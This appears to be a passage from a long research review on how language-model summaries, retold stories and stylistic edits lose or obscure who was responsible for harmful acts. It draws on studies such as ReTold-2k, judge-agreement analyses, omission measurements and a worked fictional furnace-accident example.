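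Each narrator told roughly a twelfth of the stories, but perpetrators' stories account for more than a quarter of the judgments that a story distorted the perpetrator's responsibility, and neutral observers' stories for a twentieth. Neutral observers' stories seldom distorted this responsibility, but when they did, they nearly always favoured the perpetrator. A model may treat "neutral" as a reason to avoid blaming anyone, which would matter for requests to make a text sound neutral or professional, but the experiment did not test why this happened.

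Some of the overall tilt comes from how the categories are defined. Removing the person who did a harmful act is unlikely to make that person look worse, so Vanishing Actor will nearly always count as lenient. A tilt in Causal Fading would be more informative, because obscuring a cause can help or hurt the accused.

The judges' labels for direction are also unreliable. In one example from the dataset, a victim tells the story of Retadup, malware that criminals used to create cryptocurrency and spread ransomware. Claude and GPT both labeled the story as containing unwarranted Causal Fading. Claude flagged it for presenting the ransom demand as the main harm without explaining that Retadup had delivered it, and labeled this as making the perpetrator look worse. GPT flagged it for having the virus disappear without mentioning the police operation that removed it, and recorded no effect on anyone.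 The judges applied the same category to different sentences, and the omission GPT flagged removed credit from the police rather than blame from the criminals.

### Stories that contradict nothing

Removing an actor rarely makes a text false, so a fact-checker that looks for false statements will probably miss it. To see how often this happens, Park and colleagues used a separate prompt to check each story for contradictions of its source. Of the 1,445 stories about graded events, 562 contained none, but at least one judge had found an accountability distortion in 34.0 percent of those (about 191). For neutral subjects, at least one judge had found a distortion in 24.9 percent of the 209 stories without contradictions.

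Both judges agreed in only 27 of the 562 cases, a little under 5 percent, and in 3 of the 209. This is hardly more than coincidence. If 191 stories drew a finding from at least one judge and 27 drew one from both, each judge picked out about 109 stories on average. Two judges picking that many at random would coincide on up to 21. For the neutral stories, chance alone would produce up to about 4. (The agreement may be somewhat better than this if the researchers counted only cases in which both judges named the same kind of distortion.)

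One in three is therefore the upper end of a wide range. Each judge found far more distortion in stories than in summaries, so the judges must have been responding to something real, but they seldom flagged the same stories.

A story can also pass this check without being accurate, because it can add a detail that the article never mentions without contradicting it. A stricter program that accepted only sentences the source supported would reject many of these stories for their inventions. It would still accept "Furnace 2 was kept running" as a summary of Helen Marsh's order, even though it leaves her out.

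### Losses outside the 1.4 percent

The definition of Vanishing Actor is narrow. Judges were told not to flag paraphrase or "lexical generalization", which means replacing a specific term with a broader one. If a summary changes "Helen Marsh" to "the plant manager" or "an official", a judge following these instructions may record nothing, so the study has no reliable count of such changes.

It also does not separately count acts that disappear along with their actors. A summary that mentions the failed valve but not Lund's refusals would count under Selective Omission, as would a summary missing any other substantial content. On average, the judges found such omissions in 43.7 percent of the summaries. The number that involved a responsible actor is unknown, but even a small fraction could exceed the 1.4 percent of summaries with a vanished actor.

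This definition covers decision-makers even less well, because it requires the act to be harmful. Shooting someone clearly qualifies, but refusing to fund repairs is a routine decision until something fails, so a judge could reasonably leave "repairs had been refused" out of the count.

Straight Arrow's *Google's new AI converts news stories to TikTok videos* gives an example of a lost decision from another product. The news outlet had NotebookLM turn articles into videos of about a minute and showed the results to the reporters. Olivia Marble had written about the end of a federal loan program for solar power. According to her, the video never mentioned that the Trump administration was taking the loans away, which was the news. Kennedy Sessions, who had covered settlements over abuse in New York prisons, felt that her video dropped any discussion of responsibility for the harm. A handful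 of articles can't establish how common such losses are. The ReTold-2k scheme would class Marble's case as Selective Omission, so it would not raise the rate of vanished actors above zero.

The percentages also refer to whole texts, so a summary that removes one actor out of ten would count the same as one that removes all ten. Actor recall, the share of acts whose doers remain in the summary, would distinguish them, but it can't be calculated from the published rates. About a quarter of the articles concern subjects such as trade and sport, so many of the texts had few harmful acts whose doers could be removed. The rate is probably higher among articles about crimes than overall.

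### Freedom or length?

Park and colleagues attribute the difference between summaries and stories to latitude, the freedom each task gives the writer. But their stories were also shorter, averaging 194 words against 304 for the summaries, so some of the difference could come from fitting the same events into less space. If the summaries met their target compression ratio, the articles averaged about 550 words and the stories were roughly 35% as long.

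Length might also work in the opposite direction, because a story of 194 words has fewer clauses from which an actor can disappear. The risk per clause may therefore have risen more than sixfold. The Cagliari sentence is longer than the clause it replaced, which suggests that lack of space is not the whole explanation, but one example can't establish this.

The obvious control is a plain summary of about 194 words. The researchers produced and judged summaries at two other compression ratios, but they left those out of the released dataset and did not base their conclusions on them. Even with a summary of matching length, the story prompt would still differ from the summary prompt because it also asks for a narrator, an emotional tone and vividness. A neutral third-person account, as vivid as the stories but with no assigned narrator, would help separate the effects of these differences.

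Ordinary use differs from both tasks. Few readers ask for the news in the voice of a perpetrator, and many want a paragraph or a few bullet points instead of a summary that keeps more than half of the article. The 1.4 percent rate comes from long summaries and may not hold for short ones.

The study also includes no human-written versions, so it can't show whether models omit more actors than people would under the same instructions. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human readers and model judges both rated human summaries as more informative and faithful than those of five models. That gives some reason to expect people to omit fewer actors, but a faithful summary can still leave out the doer. A novelist asked to retell a killing in the voice of a frightened neighbour might leave out the killer on purpose.

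### Where the judges and the authors disagreed

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) also found differences between judges. Ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether answers to difficult questions were correct, and they were right 96.5 percent of the time on average. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, some models' only mistakes were accepting wrong answers, while others' only mistakes were rejecting right ones. Longer instructions also tended to make the judges stricter. Different judges or a different prompt might therefore have produced quite different percentages for ReTold-2k.

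In ReTold-2k, no model graded its own work, so Claude judged texts by GPT and Gemini, while GPT judged texts by Claude and Gemini. Part of the judges' apparent difference in strictness could also reflect real differences between the texts they judged.

Three of the paper's authors then relabeled 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed, without seeing the judges' labels or each other's. In 32 of these cases, the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion had occurred, and the authors were unanimous on 13 of them. In the other 18, the judges had disagreed about whether the narrator's perspective warranted the change, and the authors were unanimous on only 2 of them. The authors' agreement on those 18 cases was slightly worse than chance (Fleiss' kappa of −0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

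| Author | Warranted | Not warranted | No distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The first author accepted nearly every change as within the narrator's rights, while the second rejected most of them. They share a first language, so translation is unlikely to explain their disagreement. The third author saw no distortion in 8 of the 18, although both judge models had found one, so the dispute was partly about what had happened to the text.

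The cases were chosen for being difficult, so they provide little evidence of how reliable the judges are on easier ones. All three people who relabeled them had also helped to write the paper, and outside readers might have divided differently. The exercise does show that "unwarranted" in the story figures depends on a rule the researchers imposed. They told the judges never to excuse a change in who did what to whom, but one of the researchers excused most of the changes when deciding actual cases.

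The judges also disagreed more often when the perpetrator was involved, in 58.8 percent of judgments compared with 3.1 percent otherwise. Much of this gap is probably due to how the judgments are counted. A judge names an affected party only after finding a distortion, so the many texts in which neither judge found one count as agreement that doesn't involve the perpetrator.

Park and colleagues conclude that nobody should merge the judges' answers into a single verdict, and they released all 94,812 judgments separately. Vaugrante and Hagendorff instead recommend combining two or three models to cancel out their individual biases. Combining models suits questions that usually have a right answer, such as whether a text still identifies the person who gave an order, because several judges are more likely to find that answer than one. Separate answers are better suited to ethical disputes,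 such as whether a grieving narrator may leave that person out, since averaging three opinions does not resolve them.

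## Which people do summaries leave out?

Summaries are most likely to leave out people who appear only once in the source and whose acts are background to the main event. Many decision-makers, including Peter Lund, fit that description. The claim that summaries tend to omit such people is an inference, based partly on short texts having room for fewer details and partly on studies in which language models left out far more than they got wrong. Those studies rarely counted people separately, so they can't show whether models omit the people responsible more often than they omit victims, places or dates.

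### Cutting a report to 60, 30 and 15 words

A language model can write a summary word by word without first making the list of important points that a person might make. It learns what to treat as important during training, so researchers have to infer those criteria from what its summaries keep.

Names are easy to cut because a sentence can stay grammatical without them. "An inspector named Webb passed the valve" is still a complete sentence without "named Webb", but not without "passed". The job title that remains may also tell an outsider more than the surname did. Someone mentioned in only one clause disappears from the summary if the summarizer drops that clause.

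Here is an 83-word extract from the fictional inquiry report on the furnace:

> In June and again in November, Peter Lund, operations director of Tarn Steel, refused to fund repairs to the relief valve on Furnace 2. In January an inspector named Webb passed the valve without testing it. On the night of 3 March the pressure alarm sounded. A supervisor named Cole silenced it, and the plant manager, Helen Marsh, ordered the crew to keep the furnace running. The valve failed, the furnace burst and the blast killed two workers, Tom Reid and Omar Aziz.

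Sixty words are enough for every act:

> Peter Lund, operations director of Tarn Steel, twice refused to fund repairs to the relief valve on Furnace 2. An inspector then passed the valve without testing it. On 3 March a supervisor silenced the pressure alarm, and plant manager Helen Marsh ordered the crew to keep the furnace running. The furnace burst, killing workers Tom Reid and Omar Aziz.

Webb and Cole have lost their names, which saved four words. At 30 words, a writer who concentrates on the night of the accident might produce this:

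> Plant manager Helen Marsh ordered the crew to keep Furnace 2 running on 3 March although its pressure alarm had sounded. A valve failed, and the blast killed two workers.

At 15 words, only the accident is left:

> Two workers died when a furnace burst at a Tarn Steel plant on 3 March.

| In the extract | 60 words | 30 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lund refuses the budget, twice | Named | Absent | Absent |
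| Webb passes the valve untested | "An inspector" | Absent | Absent |
| Cole silences the alarm | "A supervisor" | Absent | Absent |
| Marsh orders the crew to carry on | Named | Named | Absent |
| The victims, Reid and Aziz | Named | "Two workers" | "Two workers" |
| The date, 3 March | Kept | Kept | Kept |

If only names count, actor recall falls from 3/5 to 1/5 and then to 0. If job titles count as well, it starts at 5/5 and then falls just as far. Fifteen words leave no room for most of these people, but 30 words do:

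> Peter Lund twice refused valve repairs, Webb skipped a test, Cole silenced an alarm and Helen Marsh kept Furnace 2 running. It burst on 3 March and killed two workers.

This version names the person behind all five acts. It is worse in other ways, because a reader who doesn't know the case can't tell who Webb is or which of the four ran the plant. The writer has to leave something out to meet the length limit, but it doesn't have to be Lund.

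These summaries are invented, so they illustrate the options rather than what models do. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They drew up questions that summaries in each field typically answer, then checked how much of each answer remained at each length. For clinical trials, even ten-word summaries tended to include the focus of the study and the condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. By analogy, a short summary of an accident report would keep the explosion and omit the budget refusals, although the researchers tested no accident reports.

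Each model made much the same choices about what to include every time, but when Trienes and colleagues asked the models to rate the importance of each question, the ratings matched their summaries only loosely. The average rank correlation was 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. A model's answer about whether a decision-maker matters therefore doesn't reliably predict whether its summary will include that person.

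### More missing than wrong

In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) compared omissions and errors in summaries by eight small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The models summarized 1,049 court opinions and 40 articles on computer graphics. GPT-4o split the important arguments in each source into single facts, and a judge model marked each fact as present, missing or wrong in the summary.

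The table shows GPT-4o's scores for 100 of the rulings and all the articles. Coverage is the share of an argument's facts that the summary kept, averaged over arguments. The error rates are shares of all the facts pooled together, so coverage and the error rates don't add up to 100 percent.

| | Court rulings | Scientific articles |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, best model | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Coverage, human summaries | 0.99 | 0.84 |
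| Facts missing, range across models | 35.5–56.3% | 33.5–49.9% |
| Facts wrong, range across models | 2.0–4.6% | 0.2–0.8% |

When a different judge scored summaries of the full set of rulings, the best model reached 0.725 and the human summaries 0.98. Elaraby and Litman used the human score for rulings to check that their method gave expert summaries nearly perfect scores, so it is not an independent measure of how well people do. For the articles, annotators had rated the relevance of each sentence, and the best model came within four points of the human summaries.

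Larger models showed a similar imbalance. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 87 percent for faithfulness in English but 52.5 percent for completeness, the share of key facts that a summary covers. The two scores measure different things, and not all of the missing 47.5 percent is error, because a summary has to leave out some facts.

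A summary can also lose most of the detail about the parties involved even when it scores almost perfectly for avoiding invention. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had eight models summarize 445 contracts. On a scale where 1 means no invention, every model's average rounded to 1.00, yet the summaries kept only 14 to 46 percent of the attributes of important entities. The researchers counted people together with organizations, products and concepts, so the percentages don't show whether a summary lost a signatory or a product name.

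Another measure from Fahimi and colleagues can give a summary a higher score for leaving out a decision-maker. It sorts facts into main points and supporting details, then multiplies the share of main points kept by one minus the share of supporting details kept. Suppose the main points of the furnace report are Marsh's order and the deaths, and the supporting details are Lund's refusals, Webb's inspection and Cole's silencing of the alarm. A summary with only the main points scores 1. Adding Lund's refusals lowers the score to 1 × (1 − 1/3), or about 0.67. They recommend this measure for compressed summaries such as news digests, where too much detail is a fault, and their entity score for texts such as contracts.

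Omission is not the most common error in every study. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had human annotators check 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Of these, 29.7 percent skipped at least one whole turn, while 70.3 percent contained something the researchers classed as hallucination, a broad category that included swapped speakers and changed meanings as well as inventions. By the strictest standard, which counts any missing detail, 73.4 percent of the summaries had an omission. The conversations had only 4 to 20 turns, so the model had less to leave out than it would in a long ruling.

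Judges can also mistake omission for fabrication. When Fahimi and colleagues had models compress groups of related documents into 100 words, scores for avoiding hallucination fell from nearly 10 out of 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. The researchers attribute the fall to the judge treating details missing from the summary as a sign of fabrication.

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may omit less, but the judges found, on average, that the small 2026 models in ReTold-2k still left out substantial content in 43.7 percent of their summaries.

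### Missing characters

An older study of books, *FABLES*, counted the people left out of summaries more directly. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked 14 people to criticize five models' summaries of recently published books they had already read. The summaries averaged about 0.5% of the length of the books.

Readers complained that important characters were missing from 17 of 128 summaries, or about 13 percent. The counts were one of 24 for Claude 3 Opus (4.2 percent), two of 26 for each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (7.7 percent), and six of 26 for each of GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral (23.1 percent). Readers complained about missing events much more often, in 33 to 65 percent of summaries depending on the model. They did not list every omission, so the true shares are probably higher.

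Some of the omitted people were responsible for harm. One reader objected that a summary left out the principal antagonists of a novel about a house called Nhà Hoa. Two of them were also decision-makers because they had invested in turning the house into a bed-and-breakfast. Another reader noted that a summary omitted a doctor's grooming of a teenage girl. The doctor later married the girl's sister, so a count of missing characters would not detect this omission if a summary mentioned him only as the sister's husband.

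Kim and colleagues didn't separate villains from other characters, so the 13 percent doesn't measure how often summaries leave out the people responsible. Novels also give their important characters many scenes, while an inquiry report may mention only once the person who refused a repair.

### Where the person appears

Whether a summary includes a person can depend as much on where they appear in the document as on their importance. Elaraby and Litman traced which source sentences models had drawn on and found that a disproportionate share came from the beginning and end. This is a particular problem in court rulings, where the sentences that state the issues, reasons and conclusions can appear anywhere. These sentences make up under 8 percent of the rulings but two thirds of the human summaries. Coverage of them tended to be lower when their average position was later, but the correlations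 were weak, from −0.09 to −0.37, and some were not statistically significant.

In the conversations that Ramnath and colleagues studied, summaries also skipped turns from the middle most often. Kim and colleagues found that at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's book summaries overemphasized the ending.

The order of the report could therefore affect whether a summary mentions someone like Lund. A report in date order would open with his refusals. One that began with the explosion and then reconstructed its causes might put them in the middle, where a model is more likely to omit them. Repeating his name in the conclusions might help keep it in the summary, but these studies did not test that.

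### Who decided, who objected and who got the task

Meeting minutes need to identify who made a decision, who objected, if anyone, and who has to carry it out. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* includes decisions among the key facts of a meeting and reports generally lower coverage for meetings than for news. But a summary can cover the decision and still omit whoever made it, as in "the repair budget was refused".

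People who object are easily left out because an objection can be very short. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes speech software joining one person's brief remark to someone else's longer one, and summaries too generic to preserve the differences between speakers. If an engineer said only "I wouldn't run it" before Marsh spoke at length, the software could attribute the objection to Marsh, or the summary could reduce the exchange to "the team discussed the furnace".

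A transcription error can change who is assigned a task before summarization begins. In an example from *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting software, such an error led the system to assign a task to "Ryan", a name that did not occur in the meeting. The system named the right person once it had voice profiles of the participants and a list of technical terms. This is a single case, but an error like this would lead readers of the minutes to look for the wrong person.

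Models may be better at choosing what to keep from meetings than from other texts. Trienes and colleagues report separate meeting results for four models, whose choices correlated with human ratings of importance at 0.51 to 0.59 (rank correlation). The five raters agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.60. But there were only ten questions, and people's ratings may differ from what they would write in a summary.

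In court rulings, the models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, but a summary can cover a conclusion without saying who decided it. In one example from Elaraby and Litman, the conclusion is that fault for an accident "was attributed 10% to the defendant and 90% to the plaintiff". The sentence omits the judge and names neither party, so a summary could repeat it exactly and get full marks. Elaraby and Litman's categories also don't separate a dissenting judge's reasons from the majority's, so the scores can't show whether summaries mention the judges who dissented.

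An inquiry report has a similar structure to a ruling, with findings about what people did followed by conclusions and recommendations. If models treat the two alike, they will keep "the company should test its valves every year" more reliably than the finding that Webb passed a valve without testing it. This is only an analogy, and it may not hold when naming those at fault is a main purpose of the inquiry, because their names could then appear in the conclusions.

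In a small test on historical writing, The Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission* compared summaries by ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot of the first book of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text about a Greek king's debate with a monk. Claude's summary left out many personal names. All three summaries left out a female follower, the only woman in the whole work who takes an active part in the narrative. When asked to list the important omissions from its own summary, Copilot left her out again. The text gives her no name, so a program that only compared names would also have missed her. One text and three summaries can't establish a rate, but the example shows that asking a model to check its own summary may not recover a missing person.

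### Do responsible people disappear more often than others?

None of these results answers that question. A fact left out of a ruling's summary might concern a judge, a date or a point of law, and an entity left out of a contract's summary might be a product. Even for novels, there is no count of missing places to compare with the count of missing characters.

Researchers can also miss the loss because of how they decide what is important. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, estimates how important a sentence is from what clinicians included in earlier summaries. This makes sense if those summaries were good. But if safety officers had always left budget refusals out of accident summaries, a measure based on their summaries would not count Lund's absence as an omission.

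A fair comparison would start with several hundred reports in which annotators had marked the responsible actors, victims, bystanders, places and dates. Models and people would summarize each report at the same lengths. For each marked item, the researchers would record whether the summary named it, described it more vaguely or left it out. They would also need to count cases where a summary omits an event separately from cases where it mentions the event but omits the actor.

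They would then have to compare items that appeared equally often and in similar places in the source. In the furnace example, 3 March remains after every cut and Lund does not, but this doesn't show that summaries favour dates over culprits, because 3 March is the date of the explosion itself, while Lund is part of the background. The dates of his refusals, June and November, are dropped even before his name is.

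A stricter test would use two versions of the report, as similar as possible except that Lund refuses the repair budget twice in one and approves it twice in the other. The names would be fictional, so that a model's associations with real people didn't affect the result. A refusal helps explain why the valve failed, so summaries meant only to explain the accident should include Lund at least as often when he refused as when he approved. If they left him out more often when he refused, lack of space could not be the reason.

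## What happens to named actors when a model paraphrases, polishes or softens a text?

When a language model polishes a text, it usually changes far more than a human editor would. It also tends to replace verbs with nouns, which makes it easier to leave out who acted. In one small test, rewrites meant to change only the style of celebrity news dropped about half of the named people, places and other items. Studies of AI editing have mostly measured vocabulary, grammar and emotion, not whether acts are still attributed to whoever did them, so it is unknown how many of the missing names belonged to someone responsible for something.

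### More nouns, fewer passives

Models keep some of their own grammatical habits even when asked to imitate another writer. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of several thousand human texts, ranging from academic articles to film scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. The four instruction-tuned models used nominalizations roughly 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. GPT-4o was at the top of that range, but it used agentless passives only about half as often as people did.

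The increase in nominalizations outweighs the drop in agentless passives. If a human passage of 1,000 words contained 10 agentless passives and 20 nominalizations, at GPT-4o's rates it would contain 5 passives and about 42 nominalizations. The number of places where a doer could go missing would rise from 30 to about 47.

Nouns can also hide the doer more thoroughly, as in the furnace example. Reinhart and colleagues quote a sentence by Llama 3 70B for its four nominalizations. It describes schemes that reduce "deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution" but gives no indication of who cuts down the forests.

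The count of nominalizations is only a rough guide to missing actors, though, so twice as many nominalizations need not mean twice as many missing people. The count includes nouns such as "robustness", which describe a quality and have no doer. It also includes both "Lund's refusal" and "the refusal", although only the first names the actor.

The same models also used present participial clauses 2 to 5 times as often as people did. Such a clause takes its doer from the main clause. In "the furnace burst, killing two workers", the furnace does the killing, and a writer would need a separate clause to mention Helen Marsh's order.

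Later work supports the finding about nouns better than the finding about passives. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, had seven open-weight models write conversations, research papers, how-to articles, stories and news from short descriptions. The models used more nominalizations than people did in all five kinds of text, except for the Qwen models in stories. Nieth and colleagues do not list agentless passives among the features that moved in the same direction throughout. The heavy use of nominalizations goes back at least to GPT-3.5. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found many nominalizations in that model's essays and encyclopedia entries, but few of the past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns that a writer needs to report who did what.

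Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, is a likely cause. Reinhart and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models before and after this training, and the untuned versions used these constructions at much closer to human rates.

All of these models were writing new text, so they had no source from which to drop an actor, but the habit seems to carry over into editing. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash revised Wikipedia articles, the share of nouns rose and the share of passives fell. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of an essay edited by Gemini 2.5 Flash that shows how both can happen at once. The student had written that self-driving technology was "being tested even as this piece is being written". In the model's version, the cars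 are "currently undergoing extensive testing". The edit replaces the passive verb with a noun, and the testers are unnamed in both versions.

### Edits that go further than the request

The essay came from a set of 86 that university students wrote for or against self-driving cars before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own. They used five kinds of instruction: improve the essay generally, make only necessary corrections, fix the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

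The models replaced much more of the vocabulary than the students did. On a scale where 0 means two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students.

Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret this loss as a move away from first-person argument. That may be harmless in an opinion piece, but it matters more when the writer is the responsible actor. If the inspector in the furnace case wrote "I passed the valve without testing it", an impersonal edit could remove the only reference to him.

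Asking a model to correct grammar did not reliably preserve the content either. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, given the grammar instruction, kept the conclusion but changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's claim and no longer supports the conclusion. It also removed "perhaps" and added that "we" must first implement the cars efficiently, so in this case the edit added a vague actor where there had been none.

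In the grammar test, the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they had some reason to go beyond grammar. But the comments can't fully explain why they did, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models generally moved further from the original without the comments.

Newer and larger models make similar changes. *Voice Under Revision* examines rewrites of 300 personal stories by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning, the models used fewer clauses with verbs of action or perception (down 0.31 standard deviations), fewer causal expressions such as "because" (down 0.47) and more abstract nouns (up 0.58).

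When a model replaces a verb with a noun, readers can still tell who acted if a neighbouring sentence identifies them. In one of the stories, the writer says of a former boyfriend that "we broke up mutually over the phone". GPT-5.4 changes this to "It was a mutual decision, made over the phone". The noun "decision" leaves out who decided, but the sentence before it still begins "We broke up".

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone almost eliminated the fall in action clauses, reducing it to 0.01 standard deviations, but causal expressions still became rarer. A model given this prompt might therefore keep "Peter Lund refused the repair budget" and "the valve failed" but drop the "because" that connects them.

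Models also tend to combine sentences when they polish a text. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked several models to improve argumentative texts, including the same collection of essays on self-driving cars. On average, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 merged sentences five to eight times per essay, depending on the draft, but deleted fewer than one whole sentence. This is mildly reassuring about event omission, since the model seldom removed an act by deleting the entire sentence that described it.

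When a model merges two sentences, one act still has to go in the main clause. For example, "Peter Lund refused the repair budget. The valve failed in March." could become "The valve failed in March after Peter Lund refused the repair budget" or "After the refusal of a repair budget, the valve failed in March." Both are smoother than the original, but the second loses Lund. Llama 3.1 also added more noun phrases that describe the noun before them, as in "Peter Lund, operations director of Tarn Steel". These can help readers identify an actor, so merging does not always work against naming people.

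### A death "at the hands of a self-driving Uber"

The clearest example of a possible lost actor in these essays comes from a general edit by GPT-5 mini. The model changed the student's opening from "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber" to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber".

The original uses the noun "death" rather than a verb, but "at the hands of" identifies the doer. In the new version, the Uber is only involved. "Collision" is even vaguer, because two things can collide without either being the one that hit the other. The new version also omits the woman, so only the adjective "fatal" shows that anyone died. The construction resembles "officer-involved shooting", which lowered the share of readers who held a police officer responsible in the experiment by Moreno-Medina and colleagues.

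Abdulhai and colleagues present the passage as an example of a changed argument. Calling it actor demotion is a tentative interpretation. A car is neither a person nor an organization, so the example fits only if "Uber" stands partly for the company. The student's version didn't mention anyone who had designed, operated or approved the car, so the model had no individual decision-maker to remove. Someone might also defend the edit as fairer, since "at the hands of" assigns blame figuratively, which a careful news editor would probably avoid. But the model had no new information about the crash, and its task was to improve the essay rather than check the accusation.

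The rest of the paragraph changed in the same direction. The student wrote that self-driving cars could reduce accidents caused by "distracted drivers", and the model changed this to "human error", replacing people with an abstract cause. The student also listed objections to the cars, including that the technology is sometimes "not equipped to make a decision". The model replaced the list with an admission that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, edits by all three models tended to push the essays towards support for self-driving cars. The Uber's role in the death may therefore have been removed as part of this shift, rather than through a general tendency towards certain grammar. One sentence isn't enough to show which explanation is right, and the paper gives no count of similar changes.

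### How many names survive a rewrite

The closest figure for how many named actors survive a rewrite is a by-product of research on fake news. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) tested whether models distrust celebrity journalism because of its style. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote 50 genuine entertainment articles as conventional hard news and was meant to keep the core facts as stable as possible. According to an automatic check, the rewrites kept an average of 52.5 percent of the named entities.

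The articles also shrank, from an average of 231 words to 139. If names had disappeared only in proportion to length, about 60 percent would have remained, so the shorter text could explain most of the loss. The shortening is notable in a task intended to change style.

Named entities include places, organizations and dates as well as people, and the figure doesn't separate them. In a story about a celebrity divorce, a rewrite would presumably keep the couple's names but might drop the name of a publicist or of the restaurant where someone saw them. An automatic check may also count a name as lost when the rewrite has only shortened it. Some paraphrase prompts tell the model to keep every name exactly, but a requirement to keep "core facts" lets the model decide who is part of the core.

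Lai reviewed ten of the rewrites by hand and judged that nine had preserved the key facts well enough for the experiment. Rewrites could meet that standard and still lose half the names. For example, a rewrite that names a couple can tell readers whether they really separated, even if it omits the person further down the article who leaked the story. Many people in an inquiry report are like the leaker, because readers need their names to know who did what.

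The Wikinews experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that counting names can also miss lost information. They told models to "Revise the following news", with no instruction about style or length, and tested whether another model could still answer more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions from the revised articles. Revisions by GPT-4o mini made little difference to accuracy, while revisions by Gemini 1.5 Flash clearly lowered it. The newer Gemini 3 did better than Gemini 1.5, which suggests that this kind of loss may shrink as models improve.

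In one of the articles, President Emmanuel Macron of France "questioned how the Ukrainians were expected to protect Kharkiv". The revised text says only that something "aligns with statements from French President Macron and the U.K." It still names Macron but omits his question, and readers can't tell his statement from the British one. Actor recall would count this as a loss.

Asking a question isn't a harmful act, and the test questions in this experiment covered many kinds of facts. The fall in correct answers therefore shows that some revisions lost information, but not how often they lost who did something. Together, the two experiments leave the likely rate of loss very uncertain. DeepSeek lost nearly half the names when asked for a different style of news, while GPT-4o mini, asked only to revise, kept nearly everything the questions tested.

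### Does preference training flatten emotion?

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues argue in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models lean towards a neutral tone even when nobody asks them to soften anything. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. According to the paper, the training reduced the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores by 30 to 40 percent.

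Low variance alone doesn't show that the summaries were neutral, since summaries that were all equally angry would have zero variance. But three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found those from the preference-trained models more neutral, so some flattening probably occurred.

The explanation for it is less convincing. Preference training usually includes a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from a reference model, in this case the same model before the preference training. The training tries to maximize the average of

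R(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the source text, y is the summary, and R is the predicted reward. π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model, respectively, give to the summary. β sets how heavily the training penalizes departures from the reference model. Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that this penalty is the main cause of the lost emotion.

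In theory, a stronger penalty should have the opposite effect. The model that maximizes this expression has

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

As β grows, R/β approaches zero and the trained model comes to resemble the reference model. The reference model was the more emotional of the two, with a variance of 0.210, so a strong penalty ought to preserve emotion. The reported results go the other way:

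| Strength of the penalty (β) | Sentiment variance | Fall from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.210 | |
| 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% |
| 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% |

The variance would have to rise again at some higher value of β. Real training doesn't always reach the theoretical optimum, so the pattern isn't impossible, but it needs an explanation that the paper doesn't give. The falls also vary much more than the headline range of 30 to 40 percent suggests.

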